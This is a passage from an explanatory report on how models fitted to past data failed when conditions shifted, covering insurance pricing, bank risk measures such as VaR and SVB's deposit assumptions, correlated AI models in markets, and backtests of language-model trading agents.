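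In underwriting, the model's output affects whether the insurer offers cover at all. An insurer never sees the claims of a household it turned away, so it has the same problem as the bank that refused job-changers. Refitting a model often doesn't solve these problems quickly. *Black-box model risk in finance* (2021) notes that regulation and cost may prevent firms from recalibrating their models continuously.

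### Motor repair costs from 2021 to 2023

In 2020 Americans drove less and made fewer claims, so the newest year in insurers' records was unusually cheap. Many insurers returned part of the premium, including $3.3 billion to drivers in California, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Insurance surge expanding options for Californians in wildfire distressed areas* (2026).

Then traffic returned while cars, parts and mechanics were scarce. In the US consumer price index, used cars cost about 40% more in January 2022 than a year earlier, and vehicle repair rose by about 20% in the year to April 2023. The combined ratio of American private car insurers went from about 92% in 2020 to 101% in 2021 and 112% in 2022, and was still about 105% in 2023. State Farm, the largest of them, reported an underwriting loss of $13.4 billion on car insurance in 2022. Premiums caught up late,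 rising by about 20% during 2023, when used-car prices had already stopped climbing, and the industry returned to profit in 2024.

Rate approval lengthened the delay in some states. California's insurance commissioner approved no increases in car insurance rates for more than two years after the pandemic began, and Allstate obtained a 30% increase there only at the end of 2023.

British insurers don't need approval for their prices, yet they made similar losses. Direct Line, one of the largest, cancelled its final dividend in January 2023 after a rise in motor claims and a spell of bad weather. The Association of British Insurers reported that the average motor premium rose by 25% in 2023, so prices rose about as late as in America. Most British drivers buy annual policies, and many choose them on price-comparison websites, where an insurer that raises prices first drops down the list. Approval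 rules therefore cannot be the main cause of late price rises in general, although they probably explain why California was slower than elsewhere.

Neither country's results show how much models contributed to the losses. Insurers used regression and, increasingly, boosted trees to set drivers' prices relative to one another, but actuaries chose the trend. Some of the loss was also unavoidable, since hardly anyone in 2020 forecast a 40% rise in used-car prices.

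### Wildfire cover in California

California regulations required the long training window. Under *Catastrophe Adjustment*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, home insurers had to replace the catastrophe losses in each year's claims with an average over at least 20 years. Averaging stops one terrible year from doubling everybody's premium. But a fire season that comes once in 50 years, on average, is missing from two-thirds of 20-year windows.

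Watkins and Lee (2022), in *Use of Catastrophe Models in California Homeowners Ratemaking Formula*, calculated the wildfire rate that the 20-year rule would have allowed each year for about 750,000 hypothetical policies on real houses, roughly a tenth of the state's single-family homes. They used a catastrophe model's simulated losses from 12 of the 13 largest fires between 1991 and 2018.

A catastrophe model simulates many possible fire seasons from data on vegetation, terrain, weather and buildings, estimates the damage to each insured house, and averages the results. It can give a house a high expected loss even if no fire has ever reached it. In the study, the model's own rate barely changed.

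| Wildfire cost on a house insured for $500,000 | 20-year average | Catastrophe model |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $255 | $355 |
| 2016 | $205 | about $350 |
| 2019 | $370 | $350 |

The 20-year average fell until 2016 because the window contained few large fires, while the simulated risk stayed the same. Once the record fires of 2017 and 2018 entered the data, the rule allowed an 83% increase over two years. If the model was right, wildfire premiums had been 25% to 42% too low in nine years out of ten. The gap was largest where houses meet wild land, exceeding $300 a policy in several years, compared with at most $26 elsewhere.

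Two associations of insurers paid for the study, and its design favours the catastrophe model. The same model generated both the past losses and the "true" risk, so the study could not have shown the model to be wrong. It provides much stronger evidence that the 20-year average fluctuates than that the model's $350 was the right figure.

Pricing on past losses also helps to explain why insurers withdrew. An insurer that covered more houses near the forest could not charge more until they burned, so it had a strong reason to stop selling there. State Farm stopped writing new home policies in California in 2023. Many owners went to the FAIR Plan, a fire insurer of last resort that the state created and private companies run.

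In December 2024 California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, allowed insurers to base wildfire rates on catastrophe models. "We can no longer look to the past", he said in the California Department of Insurance's *In a California “first,” Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (2024). In return, large insurers had to commit to writing policies in the areas most at risk, at a rate of at least 85% of their statewide market share. Past losses remained the basis for ordinary claims. An earlier draft, the department's *Catastrophe Modeling and Ratemaking* (2024), also barred insurers from mixing modelled and historical losses for the same peril, a practice that would have let them pick whichever parts gave the higher rate.

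Weeks later, in January 2025, the Palisades and Eaton fires destroyed nearly 17,000 buildings in and around Los Angeles. Insurers had paid about $24 billion by March 2026, according to the state's tally, *Insured Losses from the 2025 Palisades and Eaton Wildfires* (2026). Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, put the total insured loss at $40 billion, the largest wildfire loss it has recorded. Under the old rule, $24 billion would have raised a 20-year average by $1.2 billion a year, then dropped out all at once.

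Although the new rules were in force, insurers could not use them until the department had reviewed the models. It had cleared models from Verisk, Karen Clark & Company and Moody's by mid-2025. In December 2025 it approved the first rates under the new rules, for Mercury and CSAA (*Mercury Insurance and CSAA Expand Homeowners Coverage*, 2025). CSAA's rates took effect in March 2026, almost fifteen months after the regulation did.

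State Farm instead asked for an emergency increase of about 22% for homeowners on 3 February 2025, and a 17% increase took effect on 1 June, according to the department's *Commissioner Lara adopts judge's ruling on State Farm emergency rates* (2025). The judge relied on evidence that the company's capital was running down. So even the emergency increase dealt with losses that had already happened, and it took four months. InsuranceNewsNet (2026) reported that the parties did not file a settlement until March 2026.

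The California Department of Insurance (2026) credits the reforms with avoiding the rate spikes that followed earlier fires. Its fact sheet lists nine groups of insurers and describes their increases as 6.9% or less, though one had asked for 8.5%. Five of the nine chose exactly 6.9%. Under California law, a consumer can force a public hearing on a home insurance increase of more than 7%, so the threshold seems to have influenced these requests at least as much as the catastrophe models did. An insurer whose model indicated a 20% increase might sensibly ask for 6.9% now and another 6.9% later.

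The FAIR Plan's customers faced a spike in October 2026, when its rates rose by 29% on average. But its growth has slowed. It added about 16,000 home policies in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 35,000 to 50,000 a quarter from 2024 to September 2025.

Critics think insurers gave little in return for the new rules. *Lara Black Box Model Rules Generate $571 Million in Rate Hikes* (Balber, 2026) compares the $571 million in increases sought by ten companies with about 12,000 new policies, or $47,000 for each one. The $47,000 figure is misleading because existing customers pay the increases and get cover for their own houses. But 12,000 is small compared with the roughly 680,000 home policies that the FAIR Plan's growth figures imply. Insurers could promise so little because the rules let them choose a 5% increase in policies in distressed areas instead of the 85% standard, according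 to a newspaper article on the site of Consumer Watchdog, the campaign group Balber writes for. All three companies that had to expand chose the 5% increase.

The state has since tried to shorten the wait for approval. In July 2026 the department reported its fewest pending rate filings since 2014, and in October it introduced an optional review before insurers file, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026). State Farm has applied to resume selling new policies to owners who have made their homes more fire-resistant, according to Law360's *State Farm Plans Calif. Return For Fire-Hardened Homes*.

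The arrangement may not last. Jane Kim, elected commissioner in November 2026, plans to review the reforms (Jergler, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*, 2026). She wants a compulsory public programme to insure existing homes against wildfire, which would collect $3 billion to $6 billion of the $18 billion that Californians pay for home insurance each year (ABC News, *New California insurance commissioner has a bold plan for state-run wildfire insurance*, 2026). Premiums would still depend partly on each home's wildfire risk, so the state itself would have to choose whether to estimate that risk from past losses or with a catastrophe model.

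### Long-term care insurance

Long-term care insurance pays for a nursing home or help at home. Americans usually bought it around age 60 and paid a level premium for decades before claiming. Some customers stop paying before they need care, and under most policies they get nothing back, so their premiums help cover the claims of those who stay. The insurer therefore has to predict the lapse rate, the share of customers who drop out each year.

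When insurers began selling these policies in large numbers in the 1980s and 1990s, they had little history of their own, so they drew on experience with other kinds of insurance. They commonly assumed that 4% or 5% of customers would let their policies lapse each year in the long run. The actual rate settled at about 1%.

Suppose 1,000 people buy a policy that pays $50,000 to everyone who still holds it after 20 years, with no deaths or interest. If 5% of policyholders lapse each year, 358 remain at the end, and a premium of $1,397 a year covers their claims. If only 1% lapse each year, 818 remain. The insurer collects more in premiums because people stay longer, but the total is only about $25.4 million, against claims of $40.9 million. It would have needed to charge $2,246 a year from the start, or 61% more.

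If the insurer corrects the premium after ten years, it has to recover the whole shortfall over the remaining ten, which requires an increase of 128%. Some healthy customers would then leave, and those who expected to need care would be the most likely to stay.

The insurers' contracts kept them from correcting their prices quickly. Most policies were guaranteed renewable, so the insurer could not cancel them or raise one customer's premium alone. It could raise the premium for a whole class of policies, but in each state it needed the regulator's approval. Regulators were reluctant to let companies double the bills of people in their eighties, and some states approved much smaller increases than others.

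Penn Treaty, a specialist in these policies, went into liquidation in March 2017 with about 76,000 policyholders and assets that covered only a fraction of the claims it expected. In January 2018 General Electric, which had reinsured such policies years before, announced a charge of $6.2 billion and said it would put $15 billion into reserves over seven years. Lapses were only one cause. Interest rates also fell, so the invested premiums earned less than planned, and customers lived longer and needed care for longer.

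These were actuarial projections from a handful of assumed rates, with no machine learning. They failed without any regime shift, because customers had never lapsed as often as the insurers expected. The same mistake can occur in any model trained on data from a different product. An insurer could have spotted it within a few years by counting lapses, which are known almost as soon as they happen, but changing the price took decades.

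### Hurricane forecasts after 2005

California's insurers lost money because they based their prices on the long-run average of past losses. Hurricane modellers moved away from the long-run average, and for several years that appeared to be the more expensive mistake.

The 2004 and 2005 hurricane seasons, which included Katrina, cost insurers more than $80 billion. In 2006 the three main catastrophe modelling firms, AIR Worldwide, EQECAT and Risk Management Solutions (RMS), introduced near-term models (Clark, 2009). The firms had previously estimated losses from the record since about 1900, but they now argued that the next five years would be worse than average because the Atlantic had been warmer and stormier since 1995. RMS forecast insured losses 40% above the historical average for 2006 to 2010. *Evaluation of RMS Hurricane Damage Forecast 2006-2010* (Pielke, 2009) reports that insurers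 and reinsurers used RMS's models to set prices, and that rating agencies used them to judge insurers' financial strength. A coastal homeowner with an expected hurricane loss of $1,000 a year in the long-run model would have had an expected loss of $1,400 in the near-term model.

The next seasons were mostly quiet. AIR had also started at 40% but cut its figure to 16% in 2007, Insurance Journal (2008) reported. Karen Clark, who had founded AIR and then left to start her own firm, compared the three forecasts with actual losses. Assuming a long-run average of $10 billion a year, the forecasts implied total losses of $48.8 billion to $54.6 billion for 2006 to 2009. Actual losses were $13.3 billion, PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported. By the end of 2010, the largest overestimate was $53 billion.

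Clark's firm concluded that near-term projections were not credible enough to set prices or solvency standards (quoted in Pielke, 2010). RMS replied that its models were designed to estimate an annual average, and that nobody should read them as a prediction of landfalls in one five-year period (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). Both firms had a commercial interest, since RMS sold the models and Clark's firm advised insurers on catastrophe risk.

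RMS had a point, although its argument would have been more persuasive if it had not issued a forecast for a named five-year period. The long-run average would also have overestimated losses, at $40 billion for 2006 to 2009. Only between a quarter and just over a third of the near-term models' error came from departing from that average, and the rest came from luckily mild weather.

Five seasons are also too few to settle the matter. In the long run, about 1.7 hurricanes a year hit the United States, or 8.5 in five years, but only four hit between 2006 and 2010. If the near-term view meant 25% more landfalls, a count of four would be about 3.4 times as likely under the long-run rate as under the higher one. An undecided insurer should therefore lean towards the long-run average, but not treat it as certain. No major hurricane hit the mainland United States from October 2005 until Harvey in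 August 2017, and several very costly seasons followed.

The modellers had in effect shortened their training window after two terrible years, and insurers that followed them charged their customers too much. These insurers may also have bought more reinsurance than they needed and lost business to rivals that kept the old model. Like a bank that refuses too many applicants, an insurer that charges too much gets little evidence of its mistake.

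California now gets its wildfire models from Verisk, which owns AIR, from Moody's, which bought RMS in 2021, and from Clark's firm. A wildfire model can be as wrong as a near-term hurricane model, and the state would need many fire seasons to find out.

### Insurers that rely heavily on machine learning

In principle, machine learning could help an insurer notice a shift sooner. A model that processes repair estimates and photographs of damage as they come in might detect that bumpers cost 15% more this month, well before the increase appears in the quarterly claims figures. There is little public evidence that this happens.

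Lemonade, an American company that has promoted its use of AI since it began selling home and renters' insurance, paid out about 71% of its premiums in claims in 2020, about 90% in both 2021 and 2022, 85% in 2023 and 73% in 2024. Heavy use of AI did not protect it from the same rise in costs that other insurers faced. But a severe winter storm in Texas worsened its 2021 results, it was growing quickly and adding new products, and, like other insurers, it had to wait for regulators to approve its price increases.

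Progressive, which pioneered pricing car insurance by how people drive, did much better. In 2022 its combined ratio was about 96%, while GEICO's was about 105%. Managers at Berkshire Hathaway, GEICO's parent company, have said GEICO was late to adopt driving data. That may be part of the explanation, since an insurer that can identify the worst drivers can raise their prices most. But Progressive also began raising its rates in 2021, earlier than several large rivals. An insurer that used an old-fashioned regression model but raised its rates as early might have done nearly as well.

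Insurers keep their claims data and pricing models largely private, so there is no public equivalent of the mortgage records that Kiefer and Mayock used. Their filings with American state regulators are one possible source, since these often describe the type of model behind a rate. A researcher could group car insurers by the model they used in 2020 and compare how much their loss ratios had risen by 2022. The researcher would need to match companies that sell policies of the same length in the same states, and record when each first asked for a higher rate. Otherwise, the effect of filing earlier could be mistaken for the effect of a better model.

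## Market and balance-sheet risk measured in calm periods

Although traders see their results within a day, a failing status quo assumption can go unnoticed for years, because risk figures concern rare, large losses. In the meantime, low measured risk usually allows a firm to hold larger positions.

### How a bad day enters and leaves a value at risk figure

Many banks calculate value at risk (VaR) by historical simulation. The risk system works out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, or about two years, given that day's price moves. The 1% VaR is the fifth-largest loss, because five is 1% of 500. The status quo assumption is that tomorrow will resemble a day drawn at random from the last two years.

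Suppose a desk holds £100 million of shares when a crisis brings five days of very heavy losses in one week. The days that drop out of the window that week were ordinary, and the two years after the crisis are as calm as the two years before it.

| Moment | Five largest losses in the window (£ million) | 1% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 3.1, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 | £2.4 million |
| After the first bad day | 6.0, 3.1, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5 | £2.5 million |
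| After all five bad days | 6.0, 5.2, 4.5, 4.0, 3.6 | £3.6 million |
| Two years later, once all five have left | 3.1, 2.8, 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 | £2.4 million |

The first bad day costs the desk two and a half times its VaR but raises the VaR by only 4%. A loss of £60 million would have raised it by the same amount, because the VaR is set by the fifth-largest loss, which doesn't depend on the size of the largest.

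Two years later, the VaR falls by a third within a week, although nothing has happened in the market. With a VaR limit of £3.6 million, the desk could hold £100 million of shares before that week and £150 million after it. Some firms give recent days more weight, which makes VaR rise sooner in a crisis and fall sooner afterwards.

### How calm leads to larger positions

Many funds set their positions directly from volatility, the typical size of price moves, which they usually measure as a standard deviation. The rule is

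position = risk target / measured volatility

Suppose a fund targets a typical daily move of £1 million. At a volatility of 2% a day, it holds £50 million of shares. If volatility falls to 1%, it holds £100 million. If volatility then returns to 2%, the typical daily move rises to £2 million, and the fund has to sell half its shares to get back to its target.

The fund won't sell the shares at once, because measured volatility lags actual volatility. If the fund uses the last 60 days, and daily volatility was 1% for the first 40 and 2% for the last 20, it measures √((40 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 60), or about 1.4%. It therefore still holds £71 million of shares, and its typical daily move is £1.4 million.

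Borrowing makes this worse. If the fund has £50 million of its own money, it borrows nothing when volatility is 2% and £50 million when volatility is 1%. A 10% fall in prices would cost it 10% of its capital in the first case and 20% in the second.

Volatility tends to persist from week to week, so cutting positions after it rises, as the rule requires, often avoids some losses. The rule works badly when prices jump straight from a calm market, because the position is then at its largest.

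### UBS and the positions that left no trace in VaR

The Swiss bank UBS had written down $18.7 billion on investments linked to American subprime mortgages by the end of 2007, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*. By the middle of 2008, the total was about $42.8 billion, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), in which the regulator reviewed UBS's own account of the losses and confirmed it in all relevant respects.

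About half of the total, $21.7 billion, came from the super senior layers of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO is a bond made from slices of other bonds, here mostly mortgage bonds, and its super senior layer is the last to take losses. UBS made CDOs to sell, but it kept the super senior layers because they paid so little interest that they were hard to sell. It held about $50 billion of them just before the crisis.

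The layers had AAA ratings, and UBS's risk measures relied heavily on the rating. But an AAA-rated CDO, unlike an AAA-rated government bond, depends on a cushion of lower layers, which losses can suddenly wipe out when house prices fall. UBS treated the positions as "VaR neutral", so they disappeared from key internal reports. The totals it gave senior managers also excluded positions it considered fully hedged. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses, while UBS's write-downs on super senior CDOs came to more than 40% of the $50 billion.

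Stress tests, the top executives' main tool for managing risk, should have caught this, but UBS built them on historical statistics and discarded harsher settings as unrealistic. According to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a trade-press summary of the bank's own report, the VaR and stress tests used about five years of data from a period of fairly strong growth.

Managers continued to expand, relying on these figures. In May 2007 the fixed-income business drafted a plan to expand securitisation considerably, which would have required much higher VaR limits. UBS's research analysts were publishing evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer either. After an in-house investment fund lost money, the internal auditors told a risk committee that CDO cushions can erode quickly. The committee asked for a detailed study,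 which arrived after the crisis had begun.

The commission found no evidence that UBS's managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses, or that its risk controllers had deliberately ignored such risks. That makes UBS a clearer case of entrenchment than Moody's, though the commission started from UBS's own inquiry. Financial incentives still played a part. The bank lent to its trading desks at the low rates that its strong credit rating earned, so buying large amounts of low-yielding CDOs looked profitable. VaR did not discourage these purchases because it measured their risk as close to zero.

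### Silicon Valley Bank's assumption about its depositors

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian lender to technology firms, failed on 10 March 2023. According to an April 2023 review by the Federal Reserve, one of its supervisors, SVB had tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as customers deposited money they had raised from investors. The bank put most of the new deposits into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

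A bank can measure interest-rate risk by estimating how much its equity, meaning its assets minus what it owes, would change in value if rates rose. The estimate depends on how long depositors leave their money at the old rate. Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds, $90 of deposits and $10 of equity, and the bonds lose 4% if rates rise by one percentage point. If all the depositors leave immediately, the equity falls by $4, or 40%. If they stay for two years, the bank gains about 2% of $90, or $1.80, from paying the old rate, and the equity falls by $2.20, or 22%. If they stay for three years, the gain is $2.70 and the equity falls by 13%. Changing the assumption from two years to three would therefore bring the bank within a 20% limit, even though its bonds and customers are the same.

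SVB had exceeded its limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, as rates rose, it dealt with the latest breach by changing its assumptions about the duration of its deposits. Rising rates give depositors a reason to move their money, and the Federal Reserve called the new assumptions counterintuitive. SVB also removed hedges that would have protected it. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own test of whether it could survive large withdrawals, and again switched to less conservative assumptions. Its last annual report left out the equity measure it had published for a decade, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB’s 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade*.

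On 9 March 2023, the day after SVB announced losses on bond sales and a plan to raise capital, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Management expected to lose another $100 billion the next day, which would have brought the total to about 85% of deposits. Wachovia, a much larger bank, had lost about $10 billion over eight days in 2008. A deposit model fitted to earlier runs would probably have missed the speed of this one, but SVB could have calculated the losses on its bonds from their prices.

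SVB's managers kept the existing strategy and changed the model when its results were unwelcome, rather than placing too much faith in it. No machine learning was involved. The Federal Reserve attributes these decisions to a focus on short-term profit, and executives' pay was not tied to any measure of risk.

SVB's supervisors are a better example of status quo bias. An internal Federal Reserve report on the last quarter of 2021 noted that SVB was over its equity limit, but supervisors issued no formal finding on interest-rate risk until November 2022. The satisfactory ratings SVB had earned as a smaller bank "set the default view" for its new supervisory team and made a downgrade harder.

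### The gilt crisis of September 2022

British pension schemes promise payments decades ahead, and they need more money today to cover those payments when interest rates fall. Schemes therefore buy long-dated government bonds, called gilts, which gain value when rates fall. Many also use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to give a scheme exposure to more gilts than its own money could buy. Each fund holds spare capital to absorb losses if gilt prices fall.

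On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large unfunded tax cuts. The yield on 30-year gilts, which rises when their price falls, rose by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* describes this as three times larger than any earlier move over a similar period. Even a fund prepared for a move twice the previous record would not have been prepared for this one.

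A rise of that size cuts the price of a 30-year gilt by roughly a fifth. If a fund has £100 million of its own capital and £200 million of borrowing invested in gilts, its holdings fall from £300 million to £240 million and its capital falls to £40 million. The gilts are now worth six times its capital, up from three times. To get back to three times, the fund has to raise £40 million from its pension schemes or sell half its gilts.

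The real funds faced demands for about £66 billion in extra payments and collateral before the central bank stepped in, according to *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground. Around 80% of the demands were on borrowing secured against gilts. Pension trustees could not always raise money in a day or two, so funds sold gilts, which pushed prices down and led to more demands. The deputy governor Cunliffe (2022) wrote in a letter to Parliament that staff worked overnight to design a programme of gilt purchases. Yields fell by more than a percentage point on the day the Bank announced it.

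The 30-year yield later rose further, to 5.7% in September 2025, without a similar crisis, as mallowstreet's *Why are high gilt yields not causing panic?* (2025) notes. LDI funds had strengthened their defences by then, and yields had taken three years to get there. So the funds could have coped with the level of yields in 2022, but they were wrong about how fast yields could change and had borrowed too much on that assumption.

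### Stressed VaR, expected shortfall and stress tests

After 2008 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks worldwide, added stressed VaR to the capital rules alongside ordinary VaR. Stressed VaR applies the price moves of a bad twelve-month period to today's portfolio, however long ago that period was. In the share desk example, ordinary VaR falls by 33%, from £3.6 million to £2.4 million, when the crisis leaves the window. If the bank also holds capital against a stressed VaR that stays at £3.6 million, the total falls by only 17%, from £7.2 million to £6 million.

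But stressed VaR still depends on data from a past crisis. Gilts had no earlier crisis comparable to the one in 2022, and super senior CDOs had hardly any price history.

The committee's later rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average of the losses in the worst part of the distribution. For the worst five days in the example, it is £2.7 million before the crisis and £3.4 million after the first bad day, a rise of 27% compared with 4% for VaR. A loss of £60 million would take it to £14.2 million. Expected shortfall therefore reflects the size of the worst losses, but it will also be too low if the window contains no bad days. Because it depends on a few extreme results, one unusual day can change it a lot. The rules address calm windows by calibrating expected shortfall to a period of stress, which again requires a relevant past crisis.

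Of these tools, only stress tests can include an event with no precedent. After the gilt crisis, British regulators told LDI funds to be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points, nearly twice the 2022 move and a figure nobody could have derived from pre-2022 data.

The weakness of stress tests is that people choose the scenarios, and they can choose badly or change them. UBS rejected the harsher settings, and SVB loosened a test it was failing. Regulators' scenarios can also miss important risks. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for American banks in 2022 combined a deep recession with interest rates near zero, so it did not test for rising rates, the risk that brought down SVB. A firm can reduce this problem by asking how far rates would have to rise to use up its capital, but it would still have to decide whether such a rise is plausible enough to act on.

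### Whether similar models make firms act alike

Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has argued for more than two decades that a risk model can be right for one firm but wrong for all firms together. A VaR model assumes that price moves don't depend on how firms respond to its forecasts. But if prices fall and VaR rises at every bank, banks near their limits have to sell, which lowers prices further and raises VaR again. Daníelsson and Hyun Song Shin compared this to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed on its opening day in 2000 because walkers adjusted their steps to the movement, which reinforced it. Daníelsson and co-authors have since extended the concern to AI, for instance in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023). If firms buy models from the same few suppliers and train them on the same data, they may reach the same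 conclusion at the same moment and trade on it faster than people would.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take correlated positions and act alike under stress. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, had already listed market correlation among its concerns about AI, and in October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring them. Two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that once many AI agents run on one foundation model, supervisors should worry more about the whole population of agents than about any single firm's model. The paper develops this argument mathematically and is not an official position.

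Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested the idea with language models. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that simply responded to the gap between price and true value. What remained had a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ between models. The variance of the average of N models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

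The first term shrinks as more models join, but the second does not. In the data, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and no number of models could bring the variance of their average below 0.010. The correlation was higher between more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be.

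The harm from such similarity depended on the information the models received. In a simulated market for one asset, the researchers substituted language models for traders who bought and sold at random. The more models there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then gave every model commentary saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value jumped from 100 to 120, models that accepted the commentary estimated it at below 100 and sold. With only language models in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline.

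This result partly answers Daníelsson. Firms that act alike on good information make prices more accurate, and random traders who never agree do no better. But the result doesn't show how often the shared information is wrong. The simulated misinformation was also unusually uniform, since all eight comments pointed the same way in every round, while in real markets some participants would have their own sources.

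Firms can also act alike without sharing a model. LDI funds sold gilts together because they had all borrowed against gilts, and different risk models would not have changed that. Nearly every large bank made UBS's mistake about subprime mortgages, according to the Swiss regulator, and these banks relied on the same ratings. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) distinguishes between models that happen to make the same forecast today but weigh market signals differently and models that emphasise and ignore the same signals. The first kind will probably diverge under stress, while the second will tend to make the same errors. A supervisor who compares only firms' current forecasts or positions could not tell them apart.

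### Trading agents in rising and falling markets

Some funds and private investors now let language models decide what to buy and sell. Many published systems beat the market in tests, but the tests usually cover short periods. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests two such agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on American shares from 2004 to 2024, including companies that were later delisted. The agents used models of the GPT-4o generation.

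The AI trading agents' advantage over buying and holding mostly disappeared in longer, broader tests. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023. When the test was repeated with GPT-4o, FinMem gained 5%, which still beat holding Tesla, down 20%. But across randomly chosen companies over two decades, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio (return above a risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem.

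The researchers also sorted the years by how the S&P 500 share index had done. In bull years, when it rose by at least 20%, the Sharpe ratios were 0.61 for holding, 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In bear years, when it fell by at least 20%, they were −0.28, −0.38 and −0.97. The researchers conclude that the agents were too cautious in good times and too aggressive in bad ones. But the evidence that they were too aggressive in bad times is thin, because 2008 appears to be the only bear year in the study. The index fell by slightly less than 20% in 2022.

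A newer test produced partly different results. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through three periods with company names and dates hidden. The agents chose among 56 large American companies and could hold cash.

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Average return of each model, lowest to highest | Average share of money in stocks | Simple trend-following rule |
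|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, to 11 November (rising) | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% | +19.0% |
| 2022 (falling) | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% | −5.9% |
| 2020 (crash and rebound) | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% | +67.4% |

In 2022 every model lost less than the index, mainly because the models held only 44% of their money in stocks on average. This is weak evidence of good risk control, because they also kept a large share in cash in 2020 and 2026, when it cost them money. They also held relatively little in fast-growing companies, which happened to fall furthest in 2022. Wang split each return into the part explained by general exposure to the market and to styles such as growth, and the remainder, called alpha, which would reflect skill in choosing stocks. In 91 runs, including some with real names, no alpha was statistically significant. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reports similar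 results on a different benchmark, where one model had a stock-picking alpha near zero and the others had negative alphas.

In the 2020 crash, the agents had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak on 19 February and 14% at its low on 23 March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they had raised this to only 42%. A fund that sets its positions from recent volatility would have done something similar, selling after prices fell and buying back late.

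These habits depend partly on the agent's instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, its share in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average and its largest loss from a peak shrank by nine points. The two agents in the longer study may have been too aggressive in 2008 because of how their developers set them up, and the result may not generalize to other language models. Chance also affected the results in Wang's test, where two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in 2026.

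### How knowledge of past events flatters results

A test on past data is fair only if the model has no information about what happened next. The training data for a 2025 language model includes articles explaining why Nvidia's shares soared in 2023. If a tester asks the model to trade as though it were January 2023, it may buy Nvidia because of those articles, even if the tester supplies only news from before that date.

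Wang tested GPT-5.6 Luna's recall by asking it, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Suppose a share moves up or down by 5% in each period, and a trader can bet either way. A trader who is right 75% of the time would earn an average of 2.5% a period, or about 34% over twelve periods, without any ability to forecast.

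In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the returns of five trading agents using GPT-4o before and after October 2023, when the model's training data ended. The market rose by almost the same amount in the two half-years they chose, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024, but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the second. In another test, the researchers altered or removed important inputs, such as earnings reports and price histories, and 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same.

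Both results are consistent with memorisation but don't prove it. The market's total return was similar in the two half-years, but different companies and industries may have led the rise. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, notes that a drop in performance after the cutoff could come from the model's loss of foresight or from a change in market conditions. None of the 18 studies fully dealt with model memory, and only four met the review's minimum standard for reporting results from more than one kind of market.

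Hiding names and dates makes recall harder, though a model may still recognise the pandemic crash from the pattern of prices. Testing only on dates after the training data ends is cleaner, but it leaves little to test on and excludes the years that would be most informative about a crisis. All six of Wang's models had training data that ran past 2022, so only the 2026 rally could provide a clean test, and even that period was partly contaminated for three of them.

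*TradingMoE* (2026) reports the most convincing recent success. Its developers ran the system on live share prices, without real money, from April to June 2026, using a model released that March. They also tested it on cryptocurrencies in 2025 with a model released in 2024. It beat the rival systems they selected in both tests, and memory of the outcomes can't explain its lead because both models were released before the test periods. But three months of share trading, in a year when the market was up 12% by November, is too short to show how the system would behave in a long decline.

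## Monitoring for a change of regime

Anyone who relies on a model built in one regime needs a way to notice when the regime changes. A lender can check its incoming applications, compare its predictions with outcomes, or fit a second statistical model that estimates the probability that conditions have changed. The checks a lender can run earliest cost the least, but they miss the most damaging changes.

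### Checking the incoming cases

The usual check in credit is the population stability index (PSI). The lender sorts applicants into bands by score, or by one feature such as income, and compares the share in each band with the share in the training window:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

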